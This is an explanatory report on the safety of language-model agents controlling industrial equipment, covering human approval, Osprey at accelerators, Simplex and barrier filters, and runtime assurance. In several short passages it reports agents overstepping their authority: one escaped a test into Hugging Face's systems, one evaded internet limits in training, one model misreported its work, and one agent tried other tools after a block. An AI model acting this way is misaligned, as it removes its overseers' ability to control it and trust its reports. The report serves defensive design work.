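In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on how it reported its work to the user. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less likely to give up on a difficult task, and that Jain said it was hard to balance persistence with staying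 in scope. If these two goals do conflict, more capable agents will not necessarily be better at respecting limits.

Other cases that year also support keeping language models out of control and safety decisions. OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that OpenAI did release, and found it more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The article also describes an agent that got around restrictions on its internet access during training. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Our tank goes from empty to its limit in three minutes,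 which is less time than the alert alone took.

None of these agents was running industrial equipment, and some of the tests were designed to find out what a model could attack, so the cases give little evidence of how often an agent would exceed its authority at a plant. They do suggest that a limit written into an agent's instructions is not enough. That supports removing the write tool, but it equally supports keeping it and enforcing its limits outside the model. The cases are more directly relevant to the design of a read-only system. If an agent might look for access that nobody gave it, a rule against sending commands could fail, so its link to the plant has to be physically incapable of carrying them.

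### Advice since December 2025

Six of the nine agencies published further guidance in May 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). It covers agents on ordinary computer networks and refers readers to the December text for industrial equipment. It is stricter about agents than the December text, advising organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad access, especially to critical systems. It also says that a person should approve any high-impact action, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions count as high-impact.

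Yet the same document recommends increasing an agent's independence in stages, and links its most cautious advice to the fact that security practices, tests and standards are still immature. It also advises that an uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. That advice needs changing for the tank, because the inlet valve has to close first.

US agencies have kept adding to this advice. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). In a later document, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the NSA warns that AI in operational technology brings new risks and new openings for attack.

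Nuclear regulators have moved slowly. A review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found its existing rules flexible enough to adapt to AI, although the agency was also considering more specific ones, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). The NRC was still giving progress updates on regulating AI at a workshop in September 2026. In a joint report quoted by MeriTalk, the American, British and Canadian regulators called the pace of AI "somewhat antithetical" to the industry's slow and methodical way of making changes.

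Some of the NRC's guides restrict language models in a different way, by reserving tasks for qualified people. In NEI Magazine's example of radiation safety, a language model could track regulations, recommend actions and write reports, but the guides imply that only certified professionals may carry out certain tasks, however good the model's advice is.

Practice in Finland looks similar. Advania, a network supplier, surveyed the industrial network market. Its head of networks, Timo Lindfors, told the Finnish electronics magazine ETN that he knew of no site in the country where AI changes the network without a person's approval. His customers want to know what the AI proposes, why, and what the risks are. Lindfors expects them to loosen the limits as the systems prove reliable, starting with tasks whose effects they can contain and reverse. He was describing the networks that link equipment,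 not the physical process itself, and engineers can often restore a network's old configuration.

### When the operator trusts the advice

A model without the write tool can still affect the plant through the advice it gives the operator. Suppose the model reports that the level sensor is reading too high and that the tank is at 62 per cent. If the operator believes it and opens the valve, the tank may overflow just as if the agent had sent the command. The agencies recognise this danger and recommend training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses. Any scheme that relies on human approval therefore depends on how well people make these checks.

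Suppose, for illustration, that a model misses 2 in 100 developing overflows and that an operator fails to respond to 10 in 100, the rate HSE treats as typical. If the two fail independently, both will miss only 0.2 in 100. If the operator stops watching and waits for the model's warning, at least 2 in 100 will go unnoticed, ten times as many. That is still better than the operator alone. Relying on the model is worse than having only the operator if the model misses more than the operator would have, but once the operator has stopped watching, the plant's staff have no way to compare the two.

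Manual operation may also be a weaker fallback than the guidance implies. *New report urges stronger OT security...* (The IT Nerd, 2026) describes an industry coalition's report that cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. These are respondents' own estimates, and they do not show that AI caused the problem. But a plant that cannot run manually for long needs to keep its conventional automation working as a fallback if it adds a model.

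### The cost of keeping AI out

Excluding language models has little downside when dangers are fast and foreseeable. When the tank is at 80 per cent and an operator has twenty seconds to act, the trip is faster than either the operator or an agent. The downside is greater for problems that nobody designed a trip for, such as several unrelated faults on a night when one person is on shift. A model that can only advise may help that person find the right procedure sooner. At an unstaffed pumping station, nobody is there to read the advice. The station can shut itself down, but if it supplies drinking water or emergency cooling, the shutdown may itself be dangerous.

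The problem of speed is sharpest in computer security. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that on 30 November 2026 CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents to work faster and on a larger scale, including against critical infrastructure. CISA's remedies, such as segmenting networks and granting as little access as possible, fit with keeping models away from controllers. But John Harmon of Elastic, which sells security software, argues that people alone are too slow to respond. He cites his company's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection.

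Harmon still wants people to oversee critical decisions, and the December guidance itself mentions autonomous defence at levels 4 and 5. When an attack reaches the plant, however, disconnecting a compromised controller from the network may stop the attacker but also removes the tank's level from the operator's screen. An agent whose only job is to defend the network can therefore end up making a control decision.

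## The case for letting agents send commands that a person approves

A facility can give an agent a write tool and still require a person to approve what it sends. This saves work because much of an operator's effort goes into finding the right signal, looking up past values and writing a script, all of which an agent can do before it needs permission. If checking the script takes ten minutes and writing it would have taken three hours, the operator saves time and still makes the decision. The arrangement fails when the operator approves without reading, so the case for it depends partly on whether people still read the hundredth request of the day.

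Osprey, a software framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is the most fully described example on working equipment. It was first used at the Advanced Light Source (ALS), an accelerator that sends electrons around a ring to produce X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. A mistake can interrupt the beam, and *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) reports that any interruption means losing 30 minutes or more, and sometimes several hours, while dozens of experiments wait. The ALS therefore requires an operator to approve every write to the control system.

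### One command through Osprey's checks

Suppose an operator asks Osprey to narrow the gap of an undulator, a device with magnets above and below the beam that make the electrons emit X-rays. Hellert, Martino and colleagues, in *Status of Osprey*, a conference paper from May 2026, describe what happens between the request and the magnets:

1. The agent finds the channel, which is the control system's name for that gap, and writes a command or a short script.
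2. A program scans the code for risky patterns and blocks anything obviously unsafe before a person sees it.
3. The operator reads the proposed action and approves, changes or rejects it.
4. Software compares the approved action with the facility's list of permitted channels and with the limits for each channel, which come from the facility's safety database. It refuses unlisted channels and values outside the limits.
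5. The command runs in a container, an isolated environment with a controlled connection to the control system. The agent itself never gets direct access to the network that the equipment uses.

These checks catch different mistakes. The limits would block a gap that is too narrow for the device, but they would allow a permitted value sent to the wrong undulator, which only the operator is likely to notice. An older version of the code scan, described in Osprey's *Human Approval*, looks for known functions that write to EPICS, which the ALS uses. A script that writes by some other route might get past a scan like this, which is one reason to isolate the code as well.

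Osprey's *Architecture Overview* gives a different order, in which a switch that can block all writes comes first, then the limit check, then the person's approval. Checking the limits before approval spares the operator from reading requests that the software would refuse anyway. If the operator can change a value, a check after approval covers the new one. A facility could do both, since the check takes almost no computing time.

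Two details in that documentation matter to anyone copying the design. The first is that the limit check at this stage covers direct writes to a channel but not scripts, which rely on a later layer. *Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control* (Hellert, 2026) describes such a layer, which applies channel lists, value limits and rate limits to every write. The second is that a facility can set the approval rule for each tool to "always", "selective" or "skip", and under "selective" the language model, Claude, decides whether a person must approve. This goes against the security agencies' May 2026 advice not to leave that decision to the agent.

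### Why Berkeley stopped maintaining its own agent

In *Osprey*, Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) argued against agents that choose one step at a time, because such agents can lose sight of the overall goal, call tools in a poor order or miss that one step depends on another. They also give a person few natural points to intervene before something irreversible happens. Osprey's developers had built most of their agent themselves in 2025, and its planner wrote out the whole plan before any tool ran, including which results each step would take from earlier ones. Operators could approve, edit or reject individual steps, and could turn this review on or off with a typed command.

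By May 2026 the developers had replaced the planner with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They did so mainly because commercial and open-source agents change significantly within weeks, and a small accelerator team maintaining its own agent cannot keep up. A Department of Energy workshop had also recommended building on general-purpose agents, with read-only access by default and a person's approval for writes. Each facility now maintains the operator's screen, the checks, the tools and the connectors that link the agent to its control system. One setting selects the language model from more than ten providers.

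The checks around the agent matter more when the agent is this easy to change. A year of good behaviour by one model is weak evidence about its replacement, and an operator who has learned where the old model tends to go wrong has to start again. The channel list, the limits and the container work the same way with either model. Some engineers want to go further and prove that the tools have certain properties whichever model uses them.

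Hellert's 2026 description of the safety layers still includes approval of plans, code and individual writes, even though the planner is no longer used. But when an outside product writes the plan, the facility has less control over what the plan contains and how it is displayed to the operator.

### Results at three accelerators

Seven US Department of Energy accelerator facilities have deployed Osprey, and Hellert and colleagues describe results from three of them.

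The ALS experiment tested for hysteresis, which here would mean that the beam's height at a given undulator gap depends on whether the magnets opened or closed to reach it. An operator asked the agent to find the range of every gap over the past three days, then move each device from its widest to its narrowest gap and back. The agent was to sample 30 points, wait five seconds at each and measure the beam five times in a second. According to Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, in *Agentic AI at the Advanced Light Source*, the operator approved a plan before the agent carried it out. The agent then searched more than 10,000 channels, retrieved the history, wrote one script to find the ranges and another to move the magnets, and plotted the result. It found no significant hysteresis, as the physicists expected.

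Hellert and colleagues say that preparation took a few minutes with the agent, while an expert would typically need several hours. They call this a reduction of two orders of magnitude, but they do not report timing an expert on the same job. The measurement itself takes about an hour either way, so if preparation falls from four hours to four minutes, the whole job falls from five hours to a little over one.

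In the experiment, the only practical option was to approve the whole script rather than each movement. Each stop took about six seconds, so an operator approving them one by one would have had to answer a request every six seconds for an hour.

An operator at LCLS, an X-ray laser in California, asked for a tune-up in ordinary language. Osprey set up a conventional optimisation program, using records of earlier runs to choose its algorithm, variables, ranges and goals. Setting up one run by hand can take operators 15 minutes. The laser's pulses became substantially more intense, though the paper gives no figure. The optimiser chose the settings as it ran, so a person who approves a run like this approves a search within stated ranges rather than specific values.

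At Fermilab, near Chicago, Osprey helped to find a fault. It compared logbook entries, a database of equipment parameters and live readings, and within minutes found that an explanation from the logbook did not match the machine's current configuration. Fermilab's experts confirmed this. The agent only had to read data, so a site that allowed no write tool could have had the same benefit. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026) recommends treating everything a language model produces as a suggestion that needs human oversight and testing.

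Hellert and colleagues do not report how many commands the agents proposed, how many of these were wrong, how many the operators changed or rejected, or how many the limit check blocked. Without those numbers, readers cannot tell whether the approvals caught anything. A low rejection rate could come from a good agent or from inattentive operators. Osprey logs all of the agent's interactions, so the facilities probably have much of the data already. The software is also young, and one page of its documentation for version 0.10.6 describes it as both production-ready and an early-access release.

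### Approval at a beamline, in a control program and on Mars

Other projects require a person's approval at different points. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control platform being tested at one of the ALS's experimental stations. Its agent can make small movements on its own, but it needs the operator's approval to move a motor further than a set distance or to abort and reset a scan.

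Pandolfi and colleagues place the agent and its tools outside the system that protects equipment and people. That system consists of device controllers and independent safety hardware, which refuse an unsafe command whether a model or a person sent it. The confirmations are meant to reduce mistakes and to show afterwards who was responsible. For our tank, this means designing the trip as if nobody reviewed the agent's commands. This is a sound way to use human approval because no safety calculation then depends on the operator's attention. The distance threshold still needs care, because ten movements just below it add up to a large one unless the software also limits the total.

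A reviewer can catch errors that a limit on values would not, such as a control panel that points to the wrong device. In one session, a scientist asked for a panel for transferring samples, and the agent had to match the scientist's names for the motors to the registered devices. The agent marked one match as doubtful and got another wrong without marking it. The scientist corrected both. A reviewer who checks only where the agent expresses doubt will miss errors like the second one.

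Later in the same session, a check stopped the agent from editing a file to rename a label. The agent tried two other tools that could have made the same change, and paused to ask the scientist only after the checks had blocked those too. The change was harmless, but checks evidently need to block every tool that could make a refused change. Pandolfi and colleagues say they do not yet have a policy, tested against hostile prompts, for when the agent can act unattended.

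Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, describe an assistant for programming the industrial computers that run control loops, known as programmable logic controllers. It gives the agent four levels of tool access:

- Level 1, advice: the agent answers questions and calls no tools.
- Level 2, code: the agent writes a program when the engineer asks for one.
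- Level 3, compilation: the engineer starts the compiler, which reports any errors.
- Level 4, deployment: the engineer confirms that the program should go to the controller.

Kersting and Benndorf demonstrated their approach on a machine that sorts metal discs by colour. The agent wrote a program for a particular sequence of discs, and the engineer compiled and deployed it. The levels sensibly require more deliberate action as the consequences grow. However, a compiler checks only that a program is properly formed. A program that opened the tank's inlet when the level rose above 70 per cent, instead of when it fell below, would still compile. Kersting and Benndorf acknowledge that checking correctness requires hardware tests or expert review, and their quantitative evaluation is still to come.

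Deploying a program is also a much bigger decision than sending a command. If an operator wrongly approves one valve opening, the mistake happens once, but a mistake in a control program that an engineer approves can recur whenever the same conditions do.

The most favourable case for human review is a pair of drives by NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude to plan the drives in December 2025. According to NASA, the model analysed orbital images and data on the slope of the ground, and laid out a path as a series of waypoints. The engineers ran the resulting commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

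The engineers also reviewed the routes and made only minor changes, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so the rover's drivers defined the route there more precisely. The reviewers could improve the plan because they had evidence that Claude could not have obtained by rechecking its work.

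Few control rooms suit human approval of commands as well as rover driving does. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so its drivers have always had to plan ahead and check a whole route before sending it. The rover can also steer around obstacles between waypoints by itself. The engineers estimate that Claude will halve planning time, but that estimate comes from two drives, and the company that sells Claude published it.

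### How often people catch a bad request

The best figures on how people handle an agent's requests come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests Claude Code shows them. That rate alone is little evidence of how carefully users review requests, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99 per cent.

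Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

One reason to expect better from an accelerator's operators is that the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing approval requests with an automated check. Low stakes do not easily explain why people got worse during the session, since the stakes stayed the same. Some of the decline might come from testers who click quickly and so reach their fiftieth request sooner.

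These results matter for safety calculations because Anthropic's testers failed at a rate of 0.86, far above the 0.1 that HSE treats as typical of an operator. Suppose our tank's agent proposes one command every two years that would raise the level to the trip point. The trip already gets one demand every five years from other causes, and it fails with probability 0.005 on each demand.

| Reviewer | Share of dangerous commands caught | Demands on the trip per year | Average time between overflows |
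|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.70 | 286 years |
| As attentive as Anthropic's testers | 13.6 per cent | 0.63 | 316 years |
| As reliable as HSE's typical operator | 90 per cent | 0.25 | 800 years |

The owner wanted no more than one overflow in 1,000 years. A reviewer who performs like the testers hardly changes the result, and even the good reviewer does not meet the target. An engineer who assumed the 90 per cent figure without measuring it could overestimate the time between overflows by a factor of two and a half.

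People review poorly partly because of the requests themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 the request gave the user too little information. For example, it might show a command to run a script but not what the script would do.

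Industrial requests can be just as hard to read. *From Natural Language to Control Signals* (2025) describes facilities with tens to hundreds of thousands of channels and inconsistent naming conventions that have built up over decades. An operator who sees a request to write the value 60 to one of these channels may not know which valve will open.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, and may not indicate growing trust. A facility that relaxed its rules because operators had approved the last thousand commands could therefore be mistaking habit or fatigue for trust. One person interviewed for the study had refused several requests, then saw the agent carry on another way and could not tell whether it still stayed within the boundary.

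Even someone who reads every request may defer to the agent. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when that took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that wrong advice from decision-support software made a wrong clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely.

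Automation bias may be weaker among experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks close to their real work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

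Accelerator operators are experts with a great deal at stake, so they should do better than Anthropic's testers. But requests in a control room would compete with alarms for attention, and none of these figures comes from a control room. A facility could test its own operators with Anthropic's method. The software would occasionally show a dangerous request, which it would not carry out even if the operator approved it, and the facility would record how many operators refused.

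### Fewer and larger approvals

People who favour human approval can reply that these failures come from asking too often about things that are too small. A system could instead ask for one decision on a whole plan, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several that do. Anthropic's data offer some support. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests, so they evidently read the plans. But someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure does not measure how often they would notice a dangerous one.

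Asking users for approval less often is not enough by itself to prevent agents from overreaching. In the study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance on what an agent could do, what it could never do and when it had to ask. They saw fewer requests about actions that exceeded the agent's task than people using the other designs, but they approved more of them. The agents carried out 148 such actions under the users' rules, 133 of which the users had personally approved.

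Only 26 of the 140 rules allowed or banned an action outright, and the other 114 left the decision for later. Banning the actions that involved private data would have blocked all the overreach of that kind in the study without blocking any work the agent needed to do. For equipment, this suggests that designers should ban commands the agent never needs and have the operator review only those that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

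How much each approval should cover is a trade-off, which the tank illustrates.

| The operator approves | Example | How often | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each command | Open the valve to 20 per cent for 30 seconds | Up to 120 times an hour | Approval becomes a habit |
| A plan | Six openings over the next hour, with a predicted level after each | Once an hour | Later steps depend on predictions |
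| A range | Keep the level between 60 and 75 per cent until the end of the shift | Once a shift | The operator no longer sees individual commands |
| A control program | New logic for the valve's controller | Once per version | One error can recur for months |

A plan is the best fit for work like the ALS experiment, where the steps are known in advance and the equipment responds predictably. It suits fault-finding less well, because each step depends on the result of the last one.

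Whatever the approval covers, the request has to give the operator something to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that a request restate what the user wanted, apply to one exact action, show its consequences and make claims that the user can check. For the tank, "write 60 to the inlet valve" meets almost none of these conditions. A better request would show that:

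- the purpose is to refill the tank after a delivery;
- the valve will go from 40 to 60 per cent open for 30 seconds;
- the level is 70 per cent now, will reach about 80 per cent, and would set off the trip at 88 per cent;
- the agent can close the valve again but cannot remove the liquid.

The tool should calculate the prediction itself, because an agent that has misunderstood the tank will also describe the consequences wrongly. The last item follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that requests show whether an action can be undone.

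The software must then carry out exactly what the operator approved. If the agent later proposes opening the valve for 60 seconds, it needs a new approval. It also needs one to carry out an old command if the plant's state has changed since the operator approved it. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) adds that an agent's memory of having received approval must never replace the authorisation record. The model can recall an approval incorrectly, or a misleading document can lead it to conclude that it has permission.

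Larger approvals also change what the operator does afterwards. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. This kind of supervision could work well during the ALS experiment, which moved its magnets in small steps for an hour, but it would be little use when the tank is at 80 per cent with twenty seconds left.

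### Checks that do not depend on the person

The other response to the evidence on inattention is to make sure a careless approval cannot cause serious harm. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends building protection against damaging commands into the tools rather than relying on the agent to avoid them. An agent should have exclusive control of equipment while moving it, and an operator should be able to override the agent immediately.

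The same guidance recommends tools that each carry out a whole operation, as the skills in Grid-Orch do. For example, one call would run a complete measurement, instead of separate calls to move a motor, open a shutter and collect the data. The person then approves an action that makes sense on its own.

A laboratory that traps individual charged atoms has built such protection into the write path. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes an agent that designs experiments and writes the code to run them. A filter checks every call, and a separate program sends the code to the hardware only if the filter authorises it. The designers assumed that the agent is not malicious but may reason badly or read misleading text in a log, so they made a filter that does not need the agent's cooperation.

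With this protection in place, the operator can concentrate on what software checks badly, such as whether this is the right device, whether the purpose makes sense and whether a colleague is working on the equipment. Commands that only make the plant safer, such as closing the tank's inlet, should skip approval, as they skip the write tool's preconditions.

Better checks make it harder to justify asking a person about routine commands. If the write tool already refuses any opening that would take the level above 85 per cent, asking someone to approve a slight opening when the level is 65 per cent takes up their attention and adds almost no safety. Anthropic has reached this conclusion for everyday programming, where an automated check now replaces most requests by default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. On the tank, the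 first opening after maintenance might deserve such a review, since somebody may have left a drain open or a sensor disconnected.

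## The case for letting agents act alone within limits set by conventional control

Where software already enforces the limits, some engineers would let the agent act without an operator's approval. They accept that the agent may be wrong, as long as a simpler, verified component can always overrule it. They then have to show that this component works, but not that the language model is reliable or that an operator is paying attention.

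### The Simplex architecture

This idea is older than language models. Lui Sha and his colleagues presented it in 1998 as the Simplex architecture, a way to upgrade a control system safely while it runs. Sha generalised it in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's group, describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

The lecture slides in the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity* show a complex subsystem that performs better but fails more often, a simple and highly reliable fallback, and a safety check that switches between them. On our tank, the parts could be:

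- Untrusted controller: the agent, which chooses the valve openings.
- Monitor: a program that reads the level once a second.
- Trusted fallback: the tank's existing controller, which holds the level at 70 per cent.
- Switching rule: the fallback takes over at 85.5 per cent, and the agent gets the valve back once the level is below 80 per cent.

Most of the engineering goes into the switching rule. Like the trip, it has to allow for the level rising two points while the valve closes, plus half a point before the monitor's next reading. Switching at 85.5 per cent therefore keeps the level from passing 88 per cent, where the trip acts. In general, the rule should allow an action only if the fallback could still keep the tank safe afterwards. The trip stays in place as a backup. It shuts the inlet and stops the work, whereas the fallback keeps the tank in use.

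Runtime assurance is the general term for designs of this kind. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) observes that methods for verifying a new type of controller have arrived years or even decades after the controller itself. It adds that a filter between controller and equipment lets engineers use the new type sooner. *GURU* (2026) lists applications in flight control and spacecraft. Standards bodies also include the pattern in ASTM F3269 for aircraft and ISO/IEC TR 5469 for AI in functional safety.

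According to *ADMITBench* (2026), a variant called Black-Box Simplex covers controllers whose internals are unavailable, so it suits a model that a plant rents from an AI company. But language models also fail in some unfamiliar ways. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can break the tool-calling protocol or get stuck in a loop, and treats how well the older methods carry over as an open question. A switching rule that monitors only the level would not react to an agent that has stopped responding, so the watchdog and the expiry times in the write tool's contract have to cover that case.

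### Reducing a command instead of taking over

Simplex takes control of the valve away from the agent completely. A gentler filter lets the agent's command through but reduces it as much as safety requires. Engineers often build such filters from a control barrier function, written h, which measures how far the equipment is from danger. h is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones.

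*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, gives the condition that h has to meet. In every safe state x, at least one available command u must satisfy

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) · u ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. Its first term is the change without any command, and its second is the change the command causes. On the right, the function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h. The margin can therefore shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets small, and not at all once it reaches zero. Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter sends the one closest to the agent's request.

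For the tank, let h be the headroom, 90 minus the level, and let it shrink by at most a tenth each second. Ignoring any outflow, the headroom shrinks exactly as fast as the tank fills, so the rule becomes

fill rate ≤ 0.1 × (90 − level)

| Level (per cent) | Headroom (points) | Highest fill rate (points a second) | Widest valve opening (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 1.0, more than the inlet can supply | 100 |
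| 85 | 5 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 86 | 4 | 0.4 | 80 |
| 88 | 2 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter allows a fill rate of 0.5 percentage points a second until the tank is 85 per cent full. If the agent still requests that rate at 88 per cent, the filter cuts it to 0.2. The level then rises ever more slowly towards 90 per cent and never exceeds it. The reduction is also gradual enough for a slow valve to follow. At 85 per cent, the valve must close by about 10 percentage points a second, and a valve that takes four seconds to close fully can close by 25.

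This filter protects the tank from overflowing, but it lets the level rise past 88 per cent, where the trip acts, so an agent that tries to fill the tank will set off the trip every time. Measuring the headroom from 87 per cent instead fixes this, but it also slows the flow from 82 per cent onwards.

A filter also changes how the equipment behaves. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) simulated an aircraft whose controller reached its target but exceeded the limit on how fast the nose may pitch. A standard barrier filter kept every flight within the limit, but while active it significantly altered the dynamics the designers had given the aircraft. On the tank, an agent that requested 60 per cent and got 40 could conclude the valve is faulty. The write tool should therefore report to the agent when the filter has changed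 a command, which adds a fourth result, ALTERED, to the three in the contract.

### Changing the model without repeating the safety argument

If this approach works, a plant can replace its language model without reopening the safety case. That would be valuable to facilities like those running Osprey, where changing the model takes one setting. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives mathematically when a model can be replaced this way.

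Their proof requires the filter to work out which actions are safe in the present state, and the agent to have no other route to the equipment. Anything outside the safe set has to trigger a fallback that engineers have certified separately. The agent must also be unable to loosen the check. A filter that skips some tests when the model reports high confidence would fail, since a model can always report high confidence. Under these conditions, the probability of an accident over a whole run is at most

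Γ + Σε + η

Here Γ is the probability that the filter's estimate of the equipment's state is ever wrong, Σε is the sum over all steps of the probability that the filter wrongly approves an action, and η is the residual risk in the fallback's design. The sum has no term for the model, and the bound holds even for an adversary that knows the filter's state and picks the worst action the filter allows. A worse model reduces only performance, because the filter rejects more of its proposed actions.

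Fixed rules, such as comparing a predicted level with 85 per cent, make Σε zero. Statistical checks do not, and the chance that they let a dangerous action through grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5 per cent of dangerous actions. An agent that tries ten different dangerous actions, each with an independent chance of passing, gets at least one through 40 per cent of the time. With fifty tries, the figure is 92 per cent. This can happen without bad intent, because agents normally try again after a refusal. A plant that uses a second language model to screen the first one's commands would have this problem.

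Wan and colleagues also prove that no filter can be both useful in one state and safe in another if the two states look the same to the sensors but require opposite decisions. For example, one tank may be 60 per cent full while another is 89 per cent full with its gauge stuck at 60. A filter that lets the agent open the valve 95 per cent of the time in the first tank must also let it do so 95 per cent of the time in the second. Adding a sensor can solve this, but improving the software cannot, because it would still receive the same reading.

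The paper is a draft with proofs but no experiments, and it covers only a single filter. The calculation has to be redone if separate filters guard separate valves. The paper also assumes that the certified fallback already exists, though for much equipment, most of the work is in building one.

### A fault-recovery agent with checked plans

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, built an agent to keep a process plant running after something breaks. It uses a language model to suggest a remedy and conventional software to decide whether the plant may try it:

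1. Monitoring software, which contains no language model, detects the fault and passes on what it is.
2. The model reads an extract from a database that links the plant's equipment, faults, operating states and limits. It chooses a state for the plant to move to.
3. A second call to the model turns this choice into commands, such as which pumps to run or which setpoints to change.
4. A simulator runs the commands on a copy of the plant that has the same fault.
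5. Fixed rules check the outcome against the interlocks, the operating limits, the allowed recovery time, and how far and fast each actuator may move.
6. If the plan fails a check, the model receives the reason and tries again. If it finds no acceptable plan in time, a conventional safety system takes over.

Vyas and colleagues tested this on two simulated plants. One mixes liquids in a fixed sequence, using four connected tanks with pumps and on-off valves. The other is a stirred reactor in which three ordinary control loops hold the flow, level and temperature. They used two small OpenAI models, both well behind current ones, and ran each fault ten times.

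| Plant | Fault | Successes in ten, GPT-4.1-mini | Successes in ten, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing tanks | Failed pump | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing tanks | Weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing tanks | Clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing tanks | Faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing tanks | Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Fouling, which reduces cooling | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor | Weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck almost closed | 10 | 4 |

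On the mixing tanks, GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that the plan needed, but it made the mistake of adding unnecessary ones. With the weakened pump, for example, it often switched on the main pump as well, even though the plan had already routed the liquid another way. Rejecting a plan and explaining why helped with slips but not with deeper misunderstandings. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two corrections per run and always succeeded, while GPT-4o-mini failed in every run that needed correcting.

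On the reactor, a run in which the conventional fallback took over counts as a failure, even if the plant kept running. The success rates therefore measure how useful the agent is, and a failed run may still have been safe. As a baseline, Vyas and colleagues ran each model ten times on each plant without a fault, and each kept the plant operating normally. They did not compare the agent with an operator, a conventional fault-handling program, or the same agent without the checks. The results therefore do not show how many accidents the checks prevented or whether the plants needed a language model.

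In one reactor run, fouling reduced the cooling and the temperature rose past its normal safety threshold. The plant recovered only when the agent's new setpoint cut the inflow. If the trip had been set at that threshold, it would have been needed before the plant recovered. An average run took 33 to 52 seconds, depending on the plant and model, which is long for a process as fast as our tank.

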